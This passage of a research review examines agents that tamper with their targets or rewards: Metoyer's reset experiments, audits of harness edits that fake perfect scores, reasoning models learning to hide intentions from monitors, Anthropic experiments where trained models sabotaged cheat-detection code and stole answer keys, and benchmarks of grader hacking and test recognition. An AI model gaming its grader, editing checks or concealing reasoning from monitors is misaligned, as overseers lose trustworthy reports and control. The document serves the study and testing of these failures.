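D is never negative, so this total is at most D_0, which is 0.75. A press only makes the next value of D zero, so the proof covers agents that press constantly. An agent that never reaches the goal gets nothing for the task, so it can earn at most 0.75 in total.

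To compare this cap with the reward for solving the task, Metoyer found the shortest solution to each of 200 layouts of DoorKey and 200 of a second task, KeyCorridor, and calculated what these and similar routes would earn. In the settings where the agents had the reset, the best of these routes earned at least 1.46 on every layout, nearly twice the cap, so abandoning the task was never the best plan on these layouts. The cap is proved for every layout, but Metoyer made this comparison only on the sampled ones, after the experiments had finished. The best routes did include one or two presses, but on a smaller grid, pressing added only about 0.01 to 0.05 points to the best plan.

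Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a policy-gradient method, and counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of its episodes over the last tenth of training. The agents solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs with the reset available and in 71 of 80 runs without it, using the same random seeds. They solved KeyCorridor in none of 20 runs with the reset and in all 20 without it.

The resettable needs could be worse than no extra reward. In one DoorKey setting, agents that received only the task reward solved 11 of 20 runs. Adding the needs raised this to 20, but adding both the needs and the reset lowered it to 1.

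Everitt and colleagues describe a 1950s experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains, and soon forgot to eat and sleep. Metoyer's agents failed differently, in that their choices stayed close to random throughout training. When their needs grew slowly, they pressed the reset on 6 to 10% of steps, less than the 14% expected from choosing among their seven actions at random. They still collected more than 90% of the 0.75 available, because an occasional press is enough to keep the needs low.

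Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that the small, frequent rewards for pressing outweighed the rare reward for reaching the goal. Most of the agents had reached the goal by chance early in training. Of the 77 runs that did so and then failed, only 7 had partly learned the task before losing it. So the reset usually kept agents from learning the task rather than making them lose what they had learned.

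In a further set of DoorKey runs, Metoyer charged the agents for each press.

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Steps spent pressing | Median episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 steps |

The agents received a penalty for every press, so p was 1 and the deterrence condition required only that the penalty exceed the gain. On the smaller grid, the best plan stops using the reset once the penalty per press exceeds 0.0114. The results are consistent with this, since a penalty just below that figure had little effect and one well above it restored the task in every run. However, Metoyer tested no penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, and the true threshold may be higher because the calculation left out the need to see new views.

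Metoyer had expected a penalty of 0.1 to fail, and recorded a prediction before the runs that the agents would keep pressing and solve the task in about 3 of 20. They did learn more slowly with that penalty than agents without the reset. With a penalty of 0.01, an ideal agent would press once and walk to the goal, but the trained agents pressed about 27 times per episode and mostly failed. A penalty just large enough to deter an ideal planner may therefore be too small to deter a real learner.

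The reset is a form of input tampering because it changes the needs that the reward function takes as input, but not the function itself or the ideal level of each need. The same arithmetic applies to changing set-points. If the heating agent changes its target to match the room's present temperature, its deficit falls to zero, just as the drive does after a press. The proof of the cap still holds, because it requires only that the deficit is never negative. A learner that could change its target with little effort each time the room cooled might get stuck in the same way.

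It is less clear whether the remedy carries over to other settings. Metoyer's agents were penalized immediately and every time, because the designer had built the reset and knew exactly which action to penalize. A principal may not discover an edited target until days later, if ever, and then has to decide whether the edit was tampering.

### Auditing agents that rewrite their own code

That decision is hardest when the agent has permission to improve its own harness. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) tests how well language models make it. In the paper's leading example, an agent submits a large set of mostly harmless changes, but two lines replace its measured accuracy with a perfect score just before the program saves the result. The next round of improvement then starts from a false record.

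The researchers count an edit as harness tampering if it breaks one of seven conditions. For instance, a measurement must support the conclusion drawn from it, a record must match what happened, and no required test may be missing. They also note whether the edit affects how the system runs, scores, selects, records or passes on a new version. The definition does not depend on the agent's intentions, so an unintentional bug can count as tampering. It also covers more than changes to a target.

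Nobody has a reliable list of which edits in past projects were tampering, so Wang and colleagues made their own test set. They took real sets of changes from three self-improving systems and had a language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, insert pairs of new edits. Both edits in a pair went in the same place and appeared to have the same purpose, but only one broke a condition. The auditor then received all the changes and the original files.

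In the easier test, Wang and colleagues pointed out a passage for the auditor to judge, and Claude Opus 5 was right 90% of the time. In the harder test, the auditor had to find the bad edits itself. The false-alarm rate below is the share of inserted harmless edits that the auditor flagged.

| Auditor | Bad edits found | False-alarm rate | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
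| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 59.8% | 3.2% | $120 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for this task | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |

The small trained model found most of the bad edits only because it flagged nearly everything. A simple classifier based on an edit's words did little better than guessing in the easier test, so vocabulary did little to distinguish the bad edits. Even the best auditors often misidentified what was wrong. Claude Opus 5 named the correct condition for 55% of the bad edits.

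These rates may not hold for real tampering. The language model that wrote the bad edits was following instructions, and people checked only a sample of the results. A self-improving agent might produce edits that are more obvious or much subtler. The harmless edits were also close imitations of bad ones, so they are probably easier to mistake for tampering than ordinary code is.

Wang and colleagues then used GPT 5.6 Luna, the cheap auditor, to audit published records from five systems. ADAS and AFlow search for better agent programs and workflows. The Darwin Gödel Machine and HyperAgents evolve agents through as many as 80 to 100 rounds of changes. ScientistOne does research and edits its own workspace but does not evolve its harness.

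| System | Rounds with at least one flagged edit | Flagged edits per round | Flagged edits inherited by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Not known |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

The percentages measure how often Luna flagged tampering, and the true rates could be quite different. Luna misses about a quarter of inserted bad edits, which would make the percentages too low, but its false alarms would make them too high. If a round contained ten harmless edits and Luna wrongly flagged each one independently with a probability of 6.3%, nearly half of all clean rounds would have a flag. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of Luna's findings by hand. The differences between systems are probably more trustworthy than the percentages themselves,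 though systems that make larger changes in each round give Luna more chances to be wrong.

The last column matters most for penalties. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, edits that Luna flagged in the first ten rounds were often still present in the final agent, dozens of rounds later. An edit that inflates an agent's score makes the system more likely to select that agent, and every descendant inherits the edit. Penalizing the descendants would be too late, since they did not make the change. The audit has to happen before selection, so that an agent with a tampered score never becomes a parent.

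The kind of tampering also differed by system. In HyperAgents, 59% of the flagged edits affected scoring, while in ADAS the largest group, 42%, affected how the system ran new versions. A detector that checked only the scoring program would miss a large part of the problem in ADAS. For the heating agent, comparing the target with a protected copy would catch a change to the number but not an edit that left cold nights out of the average deficit.

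### When most alarms are false

How far the principal can trust an auditor's flag depends on how common bad edits are, as well as on the auditor's accuracy. Claude Opus 5 found 84% of bad edits and wrongly flagged 9% of good ones. If an agent made 1,000 edits, of which 50 (5%) were bad, an audit with those rates would come out as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad edits | 42 | 8 | 50 |
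| Good edits | 89 | 861 | 950 |
| All edits | 131 | 869 | 1,000 |

Only 42 of the 131 flags, about a third, would be correct. The test set matched each bad edit with a good one, and with equal numbers of each, about nine in ten flags would be correct. The auditor is equally good at telling them apart in both cases, but here there are many more good edits for it to flag by mistake.

A penalty for every flag would still deter tampering, because a bad edit is nine times as likely to be flagged as a good one. But it would also discourage good edits. At 3.6 points per flag, the agent would lose an average of 0.34 points per good edit, so it would do better to skip any repair worth less than that. About two-thirds of the penalties would fall on good edits.

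One remedy is to investigate flagged edits before penalizing the agent for them, which means reading 131 edits instead of 1,000. Another is to require two auditors to agree. If Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.6 Luna made their mistakes independently, both would flag about 31 of the bad edits and only 6 of the good ones. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since an edit that confuses one auditor tends to confuse the other, so the real reduction in false flags would be smaller. Requiring agreement would also let 19 bad edits through instead of 8.

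An exact comparison of two targets avoids this problem. If the protected copy is 21 and the reward program is using 15, the two definitely differ, and the only possible innocent explanations are things like a disk error or an unfinished update. It therefore makes sense to attach automatic penalties to exact checks, and to use a language model's judgement to decide what a person should look at.

### Whether penalties teach concealment

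An agent can avoid a penalty for editing its target either by no longer editing it or by making the edits harder to detect. Suppose the heating agent finds a disguise that lowers the chance of detection from 84% to 20%. With a penalty of 3.6, the agent loses an average of 0.72 points for a disguised edit and gains 3, so tampering is worthwhile again unless the disguise takes more than 2.28 points of effort. The principal could restore the deterrent by raising the penalty above 15, but a larger penalty also makes an even better disguise more valuable to the agent.

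Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers monitor this text for signs of misconduct. If a developer penalizes a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model might stop mentioning shortcuts but take just as many. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would then think the penalty worked much better than it did.

OpenAI researchers ran into this problem when they included a monitor's verdict in the reward. According to *CoT Monitoring*, this at first made agents both more capable and better behaved, but with too much training the agents learned to write reasoning that hid their intentions while they continued to cheat at a significant rate. This is hard to detect, so the researchers suggest accepting somewhat worse behaviour in exchange for reasoning that monitors can still read.

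This result is strong evidence against penalizing what a model writes about its plans, but weaker evidence against penalties in general. A model can avoid a penalty on its written reasoning by taking a shortcut without mentioning it. Changing what it writes wouldn't help the heating agent, because it needs the reward program to use 15 instead of 21 to collect the 36 points, and the comparison with the protected copy detects that change. The agent could still try to attack the copy or the comparison.

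Google tries to use its monitors without training models to evade them. According to the company's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google uses alarms to find and repair weaknesses in training environments, but avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. In the heating example, the principal would respond to an alarm by fixing the file permission that allowed the edit. The edit would no longer be possible, and the agent would learn nothing about how to avoid the alarm.

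This doesn't remove the pressure entirely because, as thezvi points out, training can still affect written reasoning indirectly. For example, if developers try several versions of a training method and keep the one that sets off the fewest alarms, they may select for concealment even if the alarms were never part of the reward. Thezvi thinks this indirect pressure has not yet seriously damaged monitoring, but may be one reason monitoring is getting harder. Gemini 4 Argon can often evade monitors of its reasoning when it has a motive to, although doing so makes it worse at difficult tasks.

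*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* offers a way to judge in advance whether a penalty will make a model's reasoning harder to read, based on whether the penalty conflicts with the task reward. In one example, a model has to track a series of coin flips but is penalized for long reasoning. It needs the reasoning to get the answer, so it uses abbreviations that make its thinking less clear to a reader. Penalties that agree with the task reward, or are unrelated to it, leave the reasoning readable.

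By this test, penalizing the heating agent for writing about its target file would be dangerous while the edit still earns 36 points. Planning the edit helps the agent earn reward, but writing about the plan loses reward, so training favours planning the edit without writing about it. This conflict would not arise if a lock or a change of objective had already made the edit worthless. A penalty is therefore safest when another safeguard has already removed most of the gain from the edit, and the principal should be most wary of relying on a penalty alone.

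An agent that changes its target by persuading the householder is harder to catch, because the target service then holds a genuine, signed instruction for 15 degrees that matches the number in use. The principal can detect a problem only by judging the reports that led to the instruction. The agent writes those reports, just as a language model writes its reasoning, and it may be able to drop whatever wording is penalized and still persuade. If the principal penalizes false statements about health, for example, the agent might learn to report accurately how much money each degree costs and leave out that the baby's room is the coldest in the flat. Compensating the agent for any change of target avoids this problem, because the agent then has nothing to gain from the householder's decision.

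## Testing whether trained agents leave their targets alone

The arguments for changing an agent's objective assume that the agent pursues the objective its designer specified. But a trained neural network may have learned to pursue something else. A principal who wants to know whether a particular agent will change its target therefore has to test that agent.

### What a network learns from its reward

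Suppose a developer trains the heating agent for weeks with the target file locked. Whenever the agent does well, the room is at 21 degrees, the thermometer reads 21, and the reward program outputs a high number. A network that pursued any one of these results would have earned the same reward, so the training gives little reason to expect one goal over another. The three results differ only when the agent finds a lamp that can warm the thermometer or a target file it can edit.

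In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the terms *outer alignment*, for whether the specified objective is the right one, and *inner alignment*, for whether the trained model pursues it. Everitt and colleagues state that their work deals only with outer alignment. Their claim that a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its target is about the objective, and a network trained on that objective could still have learned to value a high number from the reward program. Everitt and colleagues call for experiments in settings where tampering is possible.

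A network can also behave worse than its objective implies simply because it doesn't follow the best plan. Metoyer's agents, for example, mostly failed a task that the best plan would have solved. If a network never touches a file that it would benefit from editing, it may behave better than its objective implies.

### Whether capable agents will seek control of their reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably try to take control of its reward. The agent they consider has to learn its goal from what it observes. It could interpret a large reward as a sign that something in the world is satisfactory, or it could interpret the reward itself as the satisfactory thing. No observation can refute the second interpretation.

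The heating agent might start with a 1% belief that its reward tracks the target number in its program and a 99% belief that it tracks the warmth of the room. Suppose it lowers the target for one step while the room is cold and receives the reward. If that result had a one in a thousand chance under the warm-room hypothesis, this one test raises the agent's belief in the other hypothesis from 1% to 91%.

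Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* restates the six premises and discusses how each could fail.

| Premise | For the heating agent | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person does | It considers that reward may come from the program's output | An agent that never asks where its reward comes from |
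| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | It sees that finding out could pay | A very pessimistic agent, or one trained to stay close to human behaviour |
| It has no strong bias against the idea that the signal itself is the goal | It doesn't dismiss the idea in advance | An agent that has only ever seen chess positions |
| Testing the idea costs little | One edit for one step costs almost nothing | An agent that cares only about the near future, or has stopped learning |
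| With enough possible actions, it can probably do whatever theory does not rule out | Some route to the reward program exists | An agent sealed in with its operator until the task ends |
| It can beat a weaker opponent at any winnable game | It outwits the householder | An agent no more capable than people |

Only the first four premises bear on whether the agent will seek control. The last two concern whether it will succeed, and Cohen needs them to conclude that such an agent would probably kill everyone. The right-hand column is the useful part for a designer, because the argument fails if a design violates any one premise. Cohen thinks few developers will violate one by accident, since long-term planning and continual learning are both valuable.

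Cohen also disagrees with Everitt and colleagues about which kind of tampering is dangerous. An agent that plans with a known reward function doesn't need to model that function as something it could change, so Cohen thinks target tampering isn't a real problem for such agents. In Cohen's view, the serious problem is input tampering, which current-objective optimization doesn't solve.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) rejects the picture of an agent working out what its reward is. Turner argues that training does not usually produce a *reward optimizer*, defined as an agent that reliably prefers reward without a completed task to a completed task without reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. If the heating agent earned reward by noticing cold rooms and firing the boiler, then training strengthened those habits and added no interest in reward.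 When the agent later discovers the file, it judges the discovery by what it already cares about. Editing the file would not serve an agent that cares about warm rooms, because it would leave the room cold and train the agent to edit the file again.

Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward. Evolution selected people for reproductive fitness, yet people care about many other things. Selecting for reward also selects equally for anything that always accompanies it, such as a warm room. Theorems about convergence to the best policy don't settle whether trained agents will want reward, because they require the agent to try everything, and a real agent can keep avoiding a drug without ever trying it.

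Turner accepts that an agent which comes across its reward button early in training will learn to press it, and advises keeping the button away until the agent can foresee the effects of pressing it. The essay covers policy-gradient training without a separate model of the world. It leaves open whether training on many unrelated tasks would strengthen thoughts about reward, which all the tasks share. Turner also had not analysed what happens when the network starts out as a language model.

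Cohen answers with the example of an agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it has to form and test ideas about what raises the score. An agent good at this has learned to seek out the source of its reward, and could find the same strategy useful outside the games. Cohen adds that people are a poor guide, since many human drives are innate.

The questions Turner left open apply to language-model agents. These agents encounter text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, and they then train on many different tasks that have little in common except being scored. Turner's reassurance is therefore weaker for them than for a robot that only picks up litter. But this doesn't show that Cohen is right to expect them to make long-term plans to seize their reward.

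### Experiments on language models

In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of increasingly complex tasks with flawed reward functions, starting with tasks that rewarded flattery. They then tested it on a task it had not trained on, in which it could edit the code that calculated its own reward. Published counts of these edits range from 8 to 45 in about 33,000 trials, depending on which edits qualify. Critics objected that the broader count included harmless changes. A model that had not trained on the earlier tasks made no such edits in 100,000 trials.

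So an agent that learned small dishonesties could go on to tamper without any training in tampering, but very rarely. A tester who ran 300 trials would have had at most about a one-in-three chance of seeing even one case.

Africa and Ting's experiment on self-grading shows cause more clearly, because two of its conditions differed only in whether the model's own grade set the reward. Overconfidence explained much of the grade inflation on summaries. On arithmetic and judging film reviews, inflation was near zero or negative when the grade didn't set the reward, so essentially all the inflation on those tasks came from the incentive. Africa and Ting warn that separating grades from reward may not be enough for a model that understands its situation, because it could inflate a grade to influence whether people deploy it.

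In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment closer to commercial training. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as a command that ends a test program early and makes it report success. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on some of Anthropic's own coding environments where these cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also scored higher on separate tests of misconduct. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

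Reading the documents did not by itself raise the misconduct scores, and neither did training on the same environments with a penalty for cheating, which helps to locate the cause. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute followed this up in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and found part of the effect outside Anthropic's production training.

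A later Anthropic experiment provides the most direct evidence on the dispute. Researchers trained a large model on 80 production environments they knew to be exploitable. In simulations, the trained model attacked outside computer systems to steal an answer key and was willing to tamper with its own reward function. Its written reasoning focused on satisfying the grader. Before this training, the model never made unauthorized attacks. The trained model appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader or when no misconduct would score well, and the researchers found no sign that it sought reward beyond the current task.

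The result partly supports both Cohen and Turner. The model came to pursue its grader's approval, which is roughly the outcome Cohen fears and Turner thought unlikely without a specific cause. But training had repeatedly rewarded cheating, which was such a cause and fits Turner's account of how reward works. The model also lacked the long-term ambition in Cohen's argument. The researchers chose environments they knew to be weak, so the experiment shows that careless training can produce this outcome but doesn't measure how often ordinary training does.

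OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward. It defines *reward-seeking* to include both models that value approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect some other aim. A heating agent of either kind might edit its target while it was being scored. The two kinds could behave differently once they believed that nobody was scoring them, but a short test would not distinguish them.

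### How often models cheat when honest work would do

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on four kinds of work: processing data, investigating logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing records from several files. Each task had six steps and could be solved without cheating. The instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring. Software that the agent could not access checked each answer and separately searched the record of commands and file access for six kinds of cheating.

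Overall cheating rates ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as DeepSeek-R1-Zero but then learned mainly from examples, cheated 0.6% of the time. This is strong evidence that training dominated by reinforcement learning is associated with more cheating, although the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

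Thaman then made the honest work harder without adding any new ways to cheat.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The cheating rate rose for all 13 models, though the increase for either Claude model alone could be due to chance. Agents also cheated more on longer chains of tasks, and cheating rose sharply at the fifth step, the first that the agent could not check for itself. A test in which the heating agent can easily warm the room may therefore be a poor guide to how it would behave on a January night with a failing boiler.

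Most of this cheating left the scorer unchanged. Faking or skipping required steps made up 31% of it and reading leaked answers 24%, so the overall rates overstate how often these models would edit a target. But tampering with the evaluation was the main kind for o3. In one instance, a model reasoned that changing the number of iterations in a speed test would be simpler than making the program faster. Yet o3 had the second-highest success rate of the 13 models, so a principal who looked only at finished work would have had no reason to worry about it.

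Simple measures, such as protecting the scorer and restricting file access, cut the average cheating rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and left task success almost unchanged. The true rates may be higher than reported. Thaman read 50 unflagged runs and found no cheating, but with so small a sample, up to 6% of unflagged runs could still contain it, which is well above the six lowest rates reported for individual models.

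All 13 models are now old. The documents that companies publish with new models describe some cases closer to target tampering, but they include few rates that outsiders could compare.

- Claude Mythos Preview twice hacked a scoring system so that it always returned a perfect score, according to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card. In another case it passed over a near-perfect answer obtained by obvious cheating and submitted one that looked less suspicious.
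- For the later Claude Fable 5, Digital Applied (2026) reports hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where grader hacking was a high risk, with 6% actively exploitative.
- OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on models that reason about how a grader will judge or reward them. It also describes a honeypot, a test with a deliberate temptation, in which the evaluation software itself contained a second answer.

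Written reasoning alone is a poor basis for counting how often models cheat. In Thaman's tests, models that showed their reasoning gave no explicit justification for 28% of their cheating. At Google, accidentally penalizing a model's written reasoning made it mention its shortcuts less and take more of them silently.

### A test with three matched conditions

The heating agent's principal wants to know whether the agent will edit its own target and, if so, whether it does so because it gains from the edit. One way to find out is to have a language-model agent run a simulated boiler.

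1. The tester builds a task of realistic length, with logs, schedules and settings for the agent to read. The instructions ask it to keep the room at the target and do not mention tampering.
2. The target sits in a settings file. Ordinary documentation explains how the system calculates the score, and the agent sees its score after every step.
3. The tester runs the same starting situations under three conditions, which differ only in who can write to the file and which copy of the target the score uses.
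4. A monitor outside the agent's reach records every read, write and refused write.
5. Some runs use a healthy boiler, some a weak one, and some a boiler that cannot reach 21 degrees at all.

| Condition | Agent can write to the file | Score depends on the file | What an edit or attempt suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | No | Yes | Willingness to get round a lock |
| Access without benefit | Yes | No, it uses a protected copy | Accident, tidying up or a misunderstanding |
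| Access with benefit | Yes | Yes | Any of these, or an edit made for the score |

The tester needs the middle condition, where editing the target brings no benefit, to distinguish carelessness from motive. Suppose the agent edits the target in 2 of 300 runs in that condition and in 15 of 300 when the edit does bring a benefit. The difference is 4.3 percentage points, with a 95% margin of about 2.6 points, so the benefit almost certainly matters. If the figures were 14 and 15, the problem would be careless file handling, and a lock would deal with it. The documentation has to be clear about when the edit brings a benefit, because an agent that wrongly expects one may make the edit in the middle condition too.

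Attempts to change the target need to be counted separately from successes. In RewardHackingAgents, locking the evaluator reduced successful tampering to zero by design, whatever the agents tried. For each run, the tester can record whether the agent looked for a way to change the target, tried to change it, succeeded, and told the principal. An agent that finds the file writable and reports the fault has behaved well, but a simple count of file accesses would not show this. An agent that tries to get past the lock forty times and fails has not behaved well, even though its success rate is zero, the same as that of an agent that never tried.

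The tester should also instruct a separate copy of the agent to change the target. If the copy can't do so, the absence of edits in the main test shows only a lack of skill.

This procedure measures how a trained model responds to the score it sees. To find out whether a training method teaches an agent to change its target, the developer has to train separate agents under the three conditions, as Africa and Ting did for self-grading, and repeat each training run several times.

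### Whether the agent accepts a new target

An agent could pass that test by keeping to 21 degrees no matter what anyone did, so the tester also has to change the target legitimately and observe how the agent responds.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Inherited Goal Drift*, using a simulated investment fund. They had a model maximize profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its original instructions to make low emissions the goal, without sending any message about the change, and watched for 10 more steps. GPT and Gemini models reliably adopted the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old one, though Sonnet did much better when it could reason at length first.

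A model can also understand the new goal but fail to act on it. In another experiment, models had instructions to switch from prioritizing low emissions to prioritizing profit after a certain point. Several put their new money into profitable stocks but kept the environmental ones they already owned. A heating agent might acknowledge a target of 18 but leave last week's schedule running at 21, so the tester should score the room's temperature rather than the agent's reply.

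For the heating agent, the test could change the target from 21 to 18 halfway through a run, with or without an announcement. In other runs, the agent receives an instruction to make the same change, but without a valid signature, and should ignore it. Some runs should also begin with a history in which an earlier agent has already lowered the target. Menon and colleagues found that models that resisted pressure when they started afresh often continued a weaker model's departures from the goal when they took over its work.

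The tester can also measure how many points an agent will give up to keep its target. Before the change to 18, the agent could delay the householder's message, losing 3 points in some runs and 10 in others. A TI-considering agent would give up as many as 7.5 points to keep its target of 21, whereas a TI-ignoring agent would give up none. An agent that gives up 3 points but not 10 is behaving as expected of a TI-considering agent, whatever its developer intended. The score in these runs must measure the whole run against 21 degrees, because an agent that expects its score to use the new target has other reasons to delay the message or let it through.

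### How many runs are enough

If an agent edits its target with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no edit in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the highest edit rate that is still plausible after n runs with no edits.

| Runs with no edit | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
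| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

One edit in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%. Menon and colleagues used ten runs for most of their experiments, which is enough to reveal large differences but not rare failures. A model that follows the right goal in all ten runs could still fail about a quarter of the time.

The acceptable rate depends on how widely the principal will use the agent. At 0.1% per day, an agent in 10,000 homes would edit about ten targets a day. Showing that the rate is no higher takes 3,000 runs with no edits. Thaman gives a cost of $5 to $50 per run for frontier models, so testing one condition would cost between $15,000 and $150,000.

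The formula also assumes that the monitor sees every edit. If it catches 84% of them, a clean result in 300 runs bounds the rate at about 1.2%. A more serious problem is that 300 runs of one situation bound the rate for that situation but reveal little about others, so 30 versions of the task with ten runs each are generally more informative than one version with 300. For example, in Thaman's results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no violations on the standard tasks, which put its rate there at 1.3% or less, but its measured rate on the harder tasks was 1.8%.

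### What a clean result leaves open

A clean result applies only to the system tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model with different safeguards, so even a change of configuration can affect the result. A more capable successor may find a route to the target that the present agent missed, or it may heat the room so easily that it has less reason to look for one. The test cannot show which effect will be stronger, and Anthropic reports that reducing reward hacking in training becomes harder as models advance.

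A model that recognizes the test is a harder problem. Suppose it recognizes 24% of the runs and behaves perfectly in those. Only 228 of 300 clean runs would then be evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognize a test, and the bound would rise from 1.0% to 1.3%. If it recognized every run, the result would be no evidence of how it behaves when unobserved. The tester can't just discard the affected runs, because a model may recognize a test without writing that it has.

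Making the test more realistic helps, as does varying the signs of evaluation to see whether behaviour changes with them, but both methods have limits. The Anthropic model trained on exploitable environments looked well behaved in ordinary alignment tests because it misbehaved mainly when a grader was visible. A heating test that hid its scoring to seem natural might miss such a model, while a test that displayed a score might let a different model realise it was being tested. The tester needs both versions. Even then, observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, as OpenAI acknowledges of its own results.

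Some evidence can come only from real use. After release, the principal can keep the same monitor running and compare how often the agent tries to change its targets with how often it tried in the test. The principal can also repeat the whole procedure whenever the model, its harness or its tools change. If attempts are ten times as common in real homes as in the simulation, the test was too easy, too unlike real use or too easy for the agent to recognize as a test.
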